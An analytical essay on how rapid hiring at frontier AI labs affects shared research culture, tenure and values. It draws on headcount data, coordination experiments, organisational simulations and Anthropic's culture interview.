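# Keeping a Shared Research Culture in Fast-Growing AI Safety Teams

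## What shared context is and how fast hiring affects it

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing severe harm, either through misuse or by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Safety teams, meaning groups whose main job is this research, work at nonprofits, government bodies and frontier labs. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many safety teams were small in 2022 and have grown quickly since, some inside companies that doubled in size every year.

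Fast growth is awkward for a research group because much of what its members know isn't written down. A newcomer can read a team's papers in a few weeks, but it takes longer to learn which experiments failed, which arguments decided the team's direction, and how much evidence colleagues expect before they believe a result.

### Terms

*Shared context* is the set of background beliefs, past results, reasons for decisions and unwritten standards that members of a group can assume they have in common. For example, Google DeepMind's safety team says "amplified oversight" where most of the field says "scalable oversight". Both mean supervising an AI system that may know more than its supervisor. The team avoids the common phrase because it could suggest monitoring very large numbers of cases, which is a separate problem. A newcomer who doesn't know this may think the phrases refer to two different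 research programs.

A *threat model* is an account of how an AI system could cause severe harm, detailed enough to guide what to study or prevent. For example, a person without training in biology might use a chatbot to get past the steps that normally stop amateurs from making a pathogen. A team with this threat model would test whether the chatbot helps with those steps. A team worried about a model that hides its aims during testing would run different experiments.

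*Research judgment*, often called research taste, is skill at choosing problems and methods and knowing when to stop, and people learn it largely by working with others. For example, Google DeepMind's safety team had to decide how much effort to spend on making current models safer in practice. Such work can reveal problems nobody would have anticipated, but one member guessed in 2024 that doing only this work would slow the team's research about tenfold. There is no rule for making such an estimate, and a new hire can do little to check it except watch how similar guesses turn out.

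*Dilution* happens when hiring lowers the share of a group's members who hold its original beliefs or norms. Suppose all 20 members of a team think deception by AI models is the main danger, and the team hires 20 more people, half of whom agree. The share drops from 100% to 75% even though nobody has changed their mind. Whether this is a loss depends on whether the original belief was right. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a *Fortune* report, Nolan (2026) writes that former employees have described something similar at Anthropic.

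### Why small teams could leave so much unwritten

Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members grew to see AI as one of the most neglected risks. People with that background had often read the same essays and argued on the same forums before they met, so the company did not have to explain to them why advanced AI might be dangerous.

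Shared context also becomes harder to maintain as a team grows. Forty people make 780 possible pairs, few enough that most pairs can have a real conversation within a year. Three hundred people make 44,850 pairs, which is too many for that.

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes the company at about the smaller of those sizes. Vendrov joined in the autumn of 2022, when about forty people worked on two floors of a San Francisco office building. A co-founder had taken him aside after lunch for a long talk about how to make AI go well, which is when Vendrov says he decided to join. When the office served all-you-can-eat sushi one evening, a co-founder wrote to the staff the next day that it set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans, and after that nobody needed a written policy on perks.

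The same memoir, however, describes a lunch where someone remarked, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk", meaning existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival. Vendrov's teammate answered that some of them were there because the technology was cool and they wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the subject changed. Even in an office of forty, people assumed more agreement than there was, and the habit of leaving things unsaid helped to hide the difference. Vendrov was in a junior role at the time and wrote from memory almost four years later, and he warns that emotionally intense moments are overrepresented. The memoir is good evidence of how one newcomer picked up the company's norms but weak evidence of what his colleagues believed.

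### The growth record since 2022

Most public headcount figures describe whole companies. The Information reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* in late 2023 that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 since the start of the year, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. The best later figures for Anthropic come from its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on October 26, 2026, for its stock-market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives the headcounts from that filing.

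| Organization | Who is in the count | Growth | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whole company | 85 to 300 during 2023 | The Information |
| Anthropic | Whole company | About 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026 | EconoTimes, from the company's filing |
| OpenAI | Whole company | 375 in February 2023 to 770 late that year | The Information |
| Google DeepMind | Main safety team only | Up 39% in 2023 and a further 37% by mid-2024, to somewhere between 30 and 50 people | The team's own figures |

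Press counts of Anthropic's staff conflict. Other reports put the company at under 200 people in late 2023 and at 3,500 in October 2026, though its own filing gave 5,300 for the end of September. Nolan's November figure of more than 5,000 agrees with the filing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, notes a likely cause. Companies and newspapers release staff counts sporadically, and a newly published number may be months old. At the average pace of growth between the two dates in the filing, Anthropic would have passed 3,500 around the start of May 2026, so a count five months out of date would explain the gap. That is only a guess, and differences in who counts as staff could also matter. The filing is preferable where the numbers disagree.

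There seems to be no solid recent headcount for OpenAI. *OpenAI Doubles Down*, an article on a news aggregator, gives a figure of 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, which looks like a target. If OpenAI reaches that number, its headcount will have slightly more than doubled every year since late 2023, which matches what a researcher at the company has said about its growth.

None of these company figures measures the growth of a safety team. Labs need more salespeople as they sell more, and Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Open roles are only a rough guide to hiring, since one posting can lead to ten hires or none. Only the Google DeepMind row in the table counts safety researchers, and its total depends on who is counted as one. It leaves out people who work on the safety of present-day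 products. Epoch AI also cautions against comparing total staff counts for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, because many OpenAI employees do support work that Google may assign to other divisions.

No comparable figure appears to be public for the safety teams at Anthropic or OpenAI. Their researchers may have been there for much more or much less time than the average employee.

### From growth to tenure

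Headcounts are useful here mainly because we can use them to calculate how long the typical member has been in the group. Suppose a group grows at a steady rate *r* per year, so its size at time *t* is N(t) = N(0)·e^(rt), and members leave at a steady rate *d* per year, regardless of how long they have been there.

Hiring has to supply the growth and also replace the leavers, so the group hires (*r* + *d*)·N(t) people per year. Now take the people who joined *a* years ago. The group was smaller then by a factor of e^(−ra), and so was its hiring. Of those hires, a fraction e^(−da) remains. Multiplying these together and dividing by the present size gives the share of today's members, per year of tenure, who have been there for *a* years:

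(*r* + *d*)·e^(−(*r* + *d*)*a*)

Tenure follows an exponential distribution. The median is ln 2/(*r* + *d*) years, and the share of members who joined within the past year is 1 − e^(−(*r* + *d*)). The distribution depends only on the sum of the growth and departure rates, so a group that grows fast and loses nobody has the same mix of old and new members as a group that stays the same size and replaces people at that same rate.

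If a team doubles every year, e^*r* = 2, so *r* is ln 2, or about 0.69. If nobody leaves, median tenure is exactly one year, and half the staff arrived within the past year. With a departure rate of *d* = 0.15, *r* + *d* is 0.84, median tenure falls to about ten months, and 57% of the staff arrived within the past year.

A departure rate of 0.15 is realistic for these companies. *#2 AI Labs*, an analysis of staff retention, found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These shares give *d* values of about 0.11, 0.12 and 0.20. These values are rough, but departures matter much less than growth in every case below.

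| Case | *r* | *d* | Median tenure | Joined within the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's safety team at its 2023 pace, no departures | 0.33 | 0 | 25 months | 28% |
| Yearly doubling, no departures | 0.69 | 0 | 12 months | 50% |
| Yearly doubling with departures | 0.69 | 0.15 | 10 months | 57% |
| Anthropic at its average pace from the end of 2024 to September 2026, no departures | 0.99 | 0 | 8 months | 63% |
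| Anthropic at the same pace with departures | 0.99 | 0.11 | 8 months | 67% |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky put median tenure at Anthropic at roughly nine months, based on the company's young age and rapid hiring. Anthropic did not supply this figure. It is close to what the formula gives, if anything a little longer. A difference of a month matters little, because the formula assumes steady growth and real hiring comes in bursts.

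华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's study of its own workforce, says that the company tripled in size over the preceding year. When a company triples in a year, at most a third of its staff can have been there at the start, so at least two-thirds must be new, however unevenly the hiring ran from month to month.

### What tenure leaves out, and how groups respond

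Tenure measures how long people have had to absorb a group's context, but not what they believe. Someone who joined last month may have worked on the same threat model elsewhere for ten years. Vendrov's teammate was at Anthropic when the whole company could have met in one room, yet did not share the motive that others took for granted.

New employees can also be experienced. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of itself, found that Anthropic has shifted its hiring away from junior technical staff, and hiring managers there now put more weight on autonomy and judgment. Junior positions fell from 27% of technical hiring in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the study. Experienced hires bring research judgment they formed elsewhere, and they may be more confident in it than a graduate would be. Motives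 can also differ by joining date. Kedrosky argued that early employees may hold their stock on much better terms than recent ones, although EconoTimes notes that he gave no figures.

How common a belief remains as a team grows depends heavily on whom the team hires. Suppose everyone in the original group holds the belief, a share *q* of new hires hold it, nobody leaves and nobody changes their mind. After *n* doublings, the share of believers is *q* + (1 − *q*)/2^*n*. If half of the hires hold the belief, the share falls to 75% after one doubling, 63% after two and 56% after three, so the group's views are soon close to those of its hires.

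A group can try to *select*, raising *q* by hiring people who already hold the belief or share the motive. It can *teach* people who arrive without the context, through courses, reading groups or apprenticeship. It can *write down* its threat models and the reasons for its decisions, which takes almost the same effort for a thousand readers as for ten. And it can *talk*, with leaders explaining themselves to the whole staff, often and at length, and staff answering back. This depends on candor, which means people say openly inside the organization what they think is wrong, including to its leaders. Talking is also the most direct way for leaders to find out that they have misjudged what newcomers believe.

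Teaching and talking take experienced people's time, which growth makes scarcer. The number of newcomers per veteran (a member with more than a year's tenure) is e^(*r* + *d*) − 1. This ratio is 1 when a group doubles yearly without departures, 1.3 when it also loses members at a rate of 0.15, and 2 at Anthropic's recent pace. Veterans at Anthropic also have other demands on their attention. Wilmers and colleagues found that even the non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

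## Experiments and simulations of growing groups

Economists and organization theorists have studied growing groups through laboratory games and computer simulations. None of the studies below involved AI researchers, and the oldest dates from 1990. Their advantage is that an experimenter can form a dozen similar groups and change only how they grow, whereas a company grows once, while its products, leaders and competitors also change.

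### Growing a group from two people to twelve

Some work is only as good as its worst part. If five people each check a new AI model for a different dangerous ability and one of them is careless, the company may release a model with a danger that the other four weren't checking for. Game theorists study this kind of work with the *minimum-effort game*, also called the weak-link game. Each player privately chooses a whole number from 1 to 7 to represent their effort. Their payment depends on that number and on the lowest number anyone in the group chose.

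Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, gave players a payoff table equivalent to this formula, in dollars:

payoff = 0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) − 0.10 × (own choice)

If everyone chooses 7, everyone earns $0.90 for the round. If everyone chooses 1, everyone earns $0.30. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 loses $0.30. Going one step below the rest of the group saves a player $0.10 but loses them $0.20, so the only good reason to choose a low number is the fear that someone else will.

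That fear should grow with the group. Suppose players consider only 7 and 1. Choosing 1 always earns $0.30, so choosing 7 pays more on average only if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above one half. A single partner therefore has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7, while each of eleven partners deciding independently has to be about 94% likely to do so. Earlier experiments collected by Weber show that high choices became much rarer as group size increased. By the fifth round, the lowest choice was 7 in 86% of 37 pairs but only 18% of 27 groups of three, and somebody was choosing 1 in all 14 groups with eight or more members.

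Yet large organizations do coordinate. Weber proposed that they can because most of them started small, settled on good habits while that was easy, and then added people who could see those habits.

To test this, he assembled students in groups of twelve. In five control sessions, all twelve played together for all 12 rounds. In nine other sessions, two students played alone for the first five or six rounds while the other ten watched. The ten then joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone had seen. All twelve were playing in the last few of the 22 rounds. Everyone knew that these newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round. In three further sessions the group grew in the same way, but newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about the earlier rounds.

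| Version | Sessions | Lowest choice in each session, fourth round with 12 players | Players choosing 7 in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve players from the start | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 5% |
| Slow growth, newcomers see the history | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 30% |
| Slow growth, newcomers don't see it | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

The control group that was still at 4 later fell to 1 as well. Slow growth with full information worked perfectly in three of the groups with history, which stayed at 7 throughout their growth. No control group reached 7 in any round. But it failed outright in three other groups with history, which had fallen to 1 by the time they reached full size.

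Growth without the history did not help. All three groups had a lowest choice of 1 by the time they had eight members, and in each group at least six of the ten newcomers chose a number below 7 on their first turn. The clearest comparison comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where Weber ran five sessions on the same growth schedule. At twelve members, the lowest choice was still 7 in both groups with the history and 1 in all three groups without it.

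The experiment is small, however. Players in the same session react to each other, so the safest analysis counts each session as one observation. Analyzed this way, the difference between the history groups and the controls is only suggestive (one-tailed p just under 0.1).

We also learn little from the main experiment about how fast is too fast, because Weber did not run a version with fast growth and visible history. The evidence on speed comes from a follow-up in which one participant, the "manager", decided when to add people. All four managers added people too quickly at first, and the lowest choice dropped. Two of them started over, grew their groups more slowly and reached twelve members with lowest choices of 6 and 7. Four sessions is very few, but none of the managers foresaw the problem.

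Some groups came to expect the lowest choice to fall when they grew. In the main experiment's growth sessions, 24 of the 34 drops in the lowest choice came in a round when the group grew. In one session the lowest choice tended to fall by one whenever someone joined, and after a while several players lowered their own choices in advance. All twelve members of one manager-led group came to follow a rule under which the lowest choice fell whenever the group grew and rose by one in every other round. A research team whose standards have slipped after two rounds of hiring might likewise come to treat a third slip as normal.

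A later experiment suggests that groups can grow well without a planned growth schedule. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave their groups and let groups merge, in a version of the game where larger groups could earn more. Most communities ended up with large groups at the efficient outcome. These started as small groups whose members made the maximum effort and trusted each other not to panic when the lowest choice dipped. People who had doubts at first came to follow the norm. The experiment supports Weber's idea that a good large group starts as a good small one, though it doesn't replicate his result, since players could leave a group they distrusted.

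### Hiring, socialization and departure

Weber's players all wanted the same outcome, but employees differ in how far they share an organization's values, and the mix changes as people join, adapt and leave. Harrison and Carroll simulate this process in *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2006), using a model they introduced in *Keeping the Faith* (*Administrative Science Quarterly*, 1991). The model tracks enculturation, meaning how fully employees have taken on the organization's culture.

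LaPlante (2006), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes how hiring, socialization and departures drive Harrison and Carroll's model. New hires fit better if the organization selects for fit, for example by having many employees interview each candidate. Socialization then changes people after they join, as colleagues press each other to adapt and managers use training classes, retreats and bonuses. People who don't fit in may leave sooner because they feel unwelcome, which Harrison and Carroll call *alienation*.

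A much simpler calculation than the simulation shows why growth and turnover can have opposite effects on culture. Each person on a team of *N* people has an enculturation score from 0 to 1, and the team's average is *C*. New hires arrive with a lower score, *h*. Adding one hire changes the average by (*h* − *C*)/(*N* + 1), which is negative, so growth dilutes the culture. Replacing a leaver who scored *c* changes the average by (*h* − *c*)/*N*, which is positive when the leaver scored lower than the replacement. Turnover can therefore strengthen a culture if the people who leave are mostly those who were poorly enculturated.

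Socialization works against dilution. Suppose it closes the gap between each member's score and 1 at a rate *s* per year, and people leave at the same rate however well they fit. Hiring pulls the average toward *h* at a rate *g*, the sum of the growth and departure rates that also sets a team's typical tenure. The average then settles where the two pulls balance:

*C* = (*s* + *g*·*h*)/(*s* + *g*)

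The table gives this average for three rates of growth. A socialization rate of 1 closes about 63% of the gap in a year, and a rate of 2 closes about 86%.

| Team | *g* | Average with *h* = 0.5, *s* = 1 | With more selective hiring (*h* = 0.8, *s* = 1) | With faster socialization (*h* = 0.5, *s* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth, some departures | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Yearly doubling with departures | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
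| Anthropic's recent pace with departures | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

With socialization, dilution stops well before the team's average falls to the level of its new hires. But the table treats the speed of socialization as independent of growth, which is too optimistic because each veteran in a fast-growing team has more newcomers to look after. If that cut *s* to 0.5 in the team that doubles yearly, the average in the first column would fall from 0.77 to 0.69. Selective hiring looks better than faster socialization in this illustration, though that depends on the numbers chosen.

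Harrison and Carroll found something similar when they used the model to study company mergers. According to LaPlante, the strongest effects came from selective hiring, socialization by management, and alienation. Pressure from colleagues was not among them. One likely reason is that colleagues pull a newcomer toward what the staff now believe, which in a diluted group is no longer the original culture.

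*Come Together*, a 2002 simulation study with the same model, covers growth after a merger. It found that growth impeded the integration of the two cultures and shrinking promoted it, but that merged firms recovered their culture fastest when they neither grew nor shrank. These results are consistent if integration means that the two sets of employees become alike, and recovery means that the culture returns to its earlier strength. A shrinking firm takes in few newcomers who could make the two groups less alike, but it may also lose people who carried the culture.

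It is uncertain how far this applies to a safety team, since a merger brings in a whole staff with its own habits, while a growing team usually takes in individuals. Carroll also urged caution about the lesson that managers should encourage poorly fitting employees to leave, because "it is based on specific assumptions in a theoretical model". One assumption that matters a great deal for research is that success means people hold the organization's culture, whether or not its beliefs are true.

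### How a group can agree too soon

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulates an organization whose beliefs can be wrong. Reality consists of 30 facts, each set at random to 1 or −1. Each of the 50 members starts with a random belief about every fact, which is 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The organization's official beliefs, called the *organizational code*, start at 0 for every fact. In a safety team, the code would include the research agenda, the training material for new staff, and what everyone knows the leaders think.

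Two kinds of change then take place in each period:

- Wherever the code has an opinion and a member disagrees with it, the member switches to the code's opinion with probability *p*₁. This is the speed of socialization.
- The code changes to match its better-informed members, meaning those who are right about more facts than the code is. If most of them disagree with the code on a fact, the code switches with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *k* is the number who disagree minus the number who don't. With *p*₂ = 0.5 and *k* = 3, for example, the chance of a switch is 87.5%.

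Members don't observe reality and don't persuade each other directly. They affect each other only through the code.

In every run, the members and the code ended up with identical beliefs, after which nothing changed. March measured how many of those beliefs were correct. Averaged over 80 runs, they were more accurate when members adopted the code slowly, and most accurate when the code also changed quickly in response to members.

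The reason is that the code can improve only by incorporating the beliefs of members who differ from it. Suppose a member is right about a fact that the code has wrong. If *p*₁ is 0.9, the chance that this member still holds the correct belief after three periods of exposure to the code is 0.1%. If *p*₁ is 0.1, the chance is 73%, which leaves much more time for the correction to enter the code.

Fast socialization is still good for each member, because the code is more accurate than the average person, but it hurts the group, which runs out of disagreement to learn from. March also tried mixing fast learners (*p*₁ = 0.9) with slow ones (*p*₁ = 0.1). The mixed group ended up better informed than a uniform group with the same average speed. Before the group reached agreement, slow learners contributed most of the improvement and fast learners got most of the benefit. March therefore doubted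 that enough people would learn slowly if they could choose their own speed.

Turnover is another source of disagreement. March simulated it by replacing randomly chosen members with newcomers whose beliefs were random. This always lowered the average member's knowledge, since the newcomers knew less than the people they replaced. But when socialization was fast, moderate turnover made the code more accurate, because the code already contained most of what the old-timers knew, while a newcomer was occasionally right about something the code had wrong. When socialization was slow, the group already had plenty of disagreement, and turnover only made the code less accurate.

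Turnover helped most when reality changed. In one set of runs, each fact had a 2% chance of flipping in every period. Without turnover, the code grew more accurate for a while and then declined to chance level, because once everyone agreed, nobody held a different belief that could correct it. When a tenth of the members left each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. This seems the closest case to AI safety, where a new generation of models can make last year's beliefs about danger out of date.

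March adds that turnover would help much less if the replacements already held beliefs close to the code. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the simulation with more realistic features, also found that low levels of turnover help and reduce the harm from fast socialization.

March's model is a limited guide to a growing team, since its membership stays at 50. Like a team with high turnover, a fast-growing team has a large share of newcomers, but it also keeps its veterans, so it is only a guess that the benefits of turnover carry over. A more serious problem is that the model updates the code from the beliefs of members who are in fact better informed. A safety team can't look up which members are right about a danger that hasn't appeared yet. If it relied on its most confident or most senior members instead, a code that changed quickly might spread their mistakes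 faster.

### Predictions for a growing research team

Weber's experiment suggests that newcomers will keep up a team's standards more often if they can see how the team has behaved. It may also matter that everyone knows they have seen it. Weber considered reporting each round's result in private messages to keep players anonymous in the sessions without history, but rejected this because the result would no longer have been common knowledge. If common knowledge matters, a document that each new hire reads alone may be less useful than a meeting where the whole team hears why a project failed, though Weber did not compare the two.

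His results also suggest that standards are most at risk just after people join, and that leaders tend to hire too fast because they don't expect this. Weber thought a manager might do better to wait for certain conditions before adding anyone than to follow a fixed schedule. For example, a research lead could delay the next round of hiring until the last group's experiments pass internal review as often as everyone else's.

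The two simulations support conflicting conclusions about hiring for fit. In Harrison and Carroll's model, selective hiring and the departure of people who don't fit strengthen the culture. In March's model, the people who don't fit are the only source of corrections, so if a team's shared beliefs are mistaken, someone who leaves because nobody agrees with them may have been right.

One way to reconcile the models is to treat norms of conduct differently from beliefs about the world. A rule that people report their failed experiments is like choosing 7 in Weber's game. Everyone gains when everyone follows it, and the team learns little from a person who doesn't. A belief about which danger is greatest is more like one of March's facts, and a team may gain by letting newcomers disagree about it for longer. The team would then teach its norms quickly but give newcomers more time before expecting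 them to share its beliefs, which bears on whether a safety team should share one threat model. In practice, norms and beliefs overlap. For example, the amount of evidence colleagues require before accepting a result is a norm, but it also reflects beliefs about how often such results turn out to be wrong.

The best amount of variety also depends on the team's task. In another model in the same paper, March shows that variable performance helps when many organizations compete and only the best result counts, even if it lowers the average somewhat, but hurts when the aim is to avoid coming last. A team looking for a new way to detect deception in AI models is closer to the first situation, since one excellent idea can make up for several failures. A team that checks models before release has more reason to want reliability.

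### Stakes, expertise and money

Weber's students could earn at most 90 cents a round, and they saw the lowest choice as soon as the round ended. In a safety team, the effects of a careless test may not be visible for years and may harm people outside the company. Without quick feedback, members may not notice that standards have dropped, and newcomers would then see a misleading history. High stakes could make people more careful than the students were, but also less willing to rely on colleagues they don't know, so it is hard to say which way the results would change.

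These studies involve almost no expertise. A newcomer to Weber's game needed to learn only a short series of numbers, and March's recruits held random beliefs. Experienced recruits, whom Anthropic now favors for technical jobs, should know much more than March's did. But if many of them trained in the same few programs, they may share the same mistakes. The benefit in March's model came from recruits who differed from the code and from one another. Research judgment is also harder to pass on than a list of true and false beliefs, so a newcomer may be able to repeat the team's conclusions long before they can reach them alone.

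Money is probably the most important omission. Weber chose a game in which everyone does best when everyone makes the maximum effort, so the only obstacle was players' doubt about what the others would do. But someone who joined a lab mainly for the salary or the stock might do better if safety work were quicker and the product shipped sooner. Showing that person a record of past effort wouldn't remove the conflict. Pay also affects who leaves. In Harrison and Carroll's model, people who don't fit the culture tend to leave, but a rising share price could keep them if leaving meant forfeiting valuable stock. It could also make it easier for some of the culture's strongest believers to resign over a disagreement, if they joined early and have already sold enough stock to live on.

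## Screening for mission: Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic tries to deal with the problem of money before anyone joins. Every candidate takes a *culture interview* about values and motives, separate from the tests of skill. It is meant to raise *q*, the share of new hires who already hold the group's beliefs or share its motives.

### How the interview works

Anthropic nominates particular employees to conduct the culture interview, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that draws on applicants and former employees. *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that these interviewers can come from any department and can veto a candidate who did well on every technical test. It also describes five rounds of interviews, in which candidates may not use AI. The article is a secondary account, so details such as the veto are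 less certain than what Mills heard from people who took part.

The company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them, a former employee told Mills. Two candidates can therefore have quite different conversations.

Interviewers ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. According to 虎嗅网, they then press for the reasoning behind each choice and encourage candidates to show where they were torn. For example, a candidate might describe a manager who wanted to ship software with a known fault. The interviewer could ask whether the candidate told anyone else, what they would have risked by speaking up, and what they would have done if the manager had insisted.

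Applicants also recall questions about money. One said an interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Others remember a milder question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue.

Interviewers also want to know what candidates think about AI risk. 虎嗅网 reports that candidates who talk only about product-level problems, such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information, rarely pass. It also reports that candidates gain a lot of credit for challenging the company if they give good reasons.

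Researchers told The Information that at most firms, a culture interview only checks that a candidate has basic social skills and can work with others. People who had gone through Anthropic's process said the interview carried more weight there and dealt more with ethics. One engineer heard from a recruiter that only a small percentage of applicants get through unscathed. The engineer also said that recruiters contact many candidates' former colleagues and friends to ask about the candidates' character.

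### From the 2022 careers page to the stock question

Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one", according to Daniela Amodei, its co-founder and president. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), the Washington Post reported that the interview appeared on a May 2022 copy of the company's careers page. Former employees told the Post that even recruits for back-office and policy jobs had to take it.

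When Anthropic wanted to hire Vendrov in autumn 2022, the recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had made the pledge. Vendrov couldn't tell whether the offer depended on his answer, and he said yes.

It is unclear when interviewers began asking about the stock going to zero. Two former employees told Mills that the question was not previously part of the process, but posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, indicate that candidates heard it in 2025. Both accounts could be true if the two employees knew the process only in its earlier years, or if the question had been on the list of suggestions for some time but not every interviewer used it.

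The date matters because it is tempting to see the question as a response to Anthropic's recent wealth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source who spoke to Axios. This became public in August 2026, at least seven months after candidates began hearing the question. He may have had the worry for much longer, but there is no direct evidence that it led to the question. The worry itself also rests on thin sourcing. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, repeats the Axios report and doesn't confirm it independently. (The title is a joke by the publication and not something Amodei said.)

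Amodei has been more open about whom he wants to keep out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reveals four types of people he refuses to* (2026) reports that, in a November 2026 conversation with JPMorgan head Jamie Dimon, he described four types of people whom Anthropic had avoided hiring even when they were highly skilled. Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), a Turkish report on the same conversation, says that the company turns down candidates who don't fit into a team, however brilliant, and prefers people with low ego who work well with others and care about the public good.

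Applicants now have a financial reason to join Anthropic that hardly existed in 2022. When the company went public in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial share price of $83, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026). By the end of the month the shares were trading around $105, which would have added about $10 million to a stake of that size. Early employees pull the average up, and a person who joins now will get much less.

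Anthropic also doesn't let candidates negotiate their pay offers. This removes the advantage of bargaining hard and may put off some people who do. It does little to discourage people who simply want to be well paid, since the company's salaries are among the highest in the industry. Landymore argues that Anthropic caused the problem itself by paying so well and preparing to go public.

### How much an interview can filter

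Suppose half of all applicants are mission-driven, meaning they want the job mainly because of the company's stated purpose. Suppose also that 90% of them pass the interview, along with 40% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 applicants, 450 mission-driven people and 200 others pass, so 69% of those who pass are mission-driven.

Now suppose the company becomes famous and rich, and only 20% of applicants are mission-driven. The same interview passes 180 mission-driven applicants and 320 others, so the mission-driven share of those who pass falls to 36%, even though the interviewers are as good as before.

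In general, if a share *p* of applicants are mission-driven, and the interview passes a fraction *a* of them and a fraction *b* of the rest, the mission-driven share of those who pass is

*p*·*a* / (*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*)

The effect is easier to see in odds, the number of mission-driven people for each person who isn't. Whatever the mix of applicants, the interview multiplies the odds by *a*/*b*, which is 2.25 in this example. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2.25 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 become 0.56 to 1. If only 20% of applicants are mission-driven, the interview would have to multiply the odds by 9 to bring the mission-driven share of those who pass back to 69%, for example by passing 90% of the mission-driven applicants and only 10% of the others.

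| Interview | Mission-driven applicants who pass | Others who pass | Result if 50% of applicants are mission-driven | Result if 20% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 40% | 69% | 36% |
| Others rehearse their answers | 90% | 70% | 56% | 24% |
| Strict and more accurate | 30% | 5% | 86% | 60% |
| Strict but no more accurate | 9% | 4% | 69% | 36% |
| Honest doubts count against people | 60% | 80% | 43% | 16% |

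A low pass rate is weak evidence that an interview works, as the two strict interviews show. If few applicants pass Anthropic's interview, the company may be identifying motives well, or it may be rejecting nearly everyone for reasons that have little to do with motive. Even the more accurate of the two strict interviews rejects 70% of the mission-driven applicants, some of whom may be excellent researchers.

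These differences add up quickly in a growing company. Suppose that all of the roughly 940 people at Anthropic at the end of 2024 were mission-driven and nobody left. If 69% of the 4,360 people who joined by September 2026 were mission-driven, the share of the whole company would now be 75%. If only 36% were, it would be 47%.

All these inputs are invented. Nobody has published the interview's real pass rates by motive, and it isn't clear how anyone could measure them, since most people have several motives for taking a job. Still, the calculation suggests that Anthropic should worry about who applies at least as much as about how well it interviews them.

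Reputation affects who applies. Some people who are concerned about AI risk decline to join OpenAI, which changes its mix of applicants before any interview. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and Fore reports that Amodei asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. One would expect new employees to give their chief executive this reason for joining, so it is weak evidence of their motives. If rivals copy the practices, as Amodei hopes, Anthropic will also lose some of its advantage in attracting these applicants.

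The stock question could help in the same way now that applicants know about it. If it led half of the applicants who aren't mission-driven to apply elsewhere, a pool that was 20% mission-driven would become 33%, and the original interview would raise that to 53%. But applicants can also prepare for the question.

### Coaching and rehearsed answers

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that some candidates spend thousands of dollars on preparation, such as private lessons or practice interviews with engineers at leading AI labs. Aline Lerner, who founded an interview-preparation company, said this is worth the money if it leads to a salary $200,000 higher. Much of this coaching is presumably for the technical rounds, and there seem to be no figures on how many people rehearse for the culture interview. Candidates could rehearse for it without paying anyone, because former applicants have posted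 the stock question online and Anthropic's careers page, which uses the word "mission" six times, leaves little doubt about which answer the company would prefer.

Candidates can easily prepare for a question about how they would feel in an imaginary situation, because a false answer takes no effort. It is harder to invent a moral quandary from their own past and keep the story consistent through twenty minutes of follow-up questions. Conversations with former colleagues are even harder to manipulate, because the candidate doesn't control what they say. The ban on AI prevents candidates from getting help during the interview, but they can still practice with a chatbot beforehand.

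The equity pledge that Vendrov describes is a different kind of test, because a person who agrees to it stands to lose money if the company enforces it. Someone with $3 million in equity would keep $1 million. A mission-driven employee might be glad to see the other $2 million go to a good cause, whereas someone who came for the money would see it only as a loss. But the test gets weaker as the company gets richer. A third of $40 million is more than $13 million, which is enough to attract someone who doesn't care about the mission.

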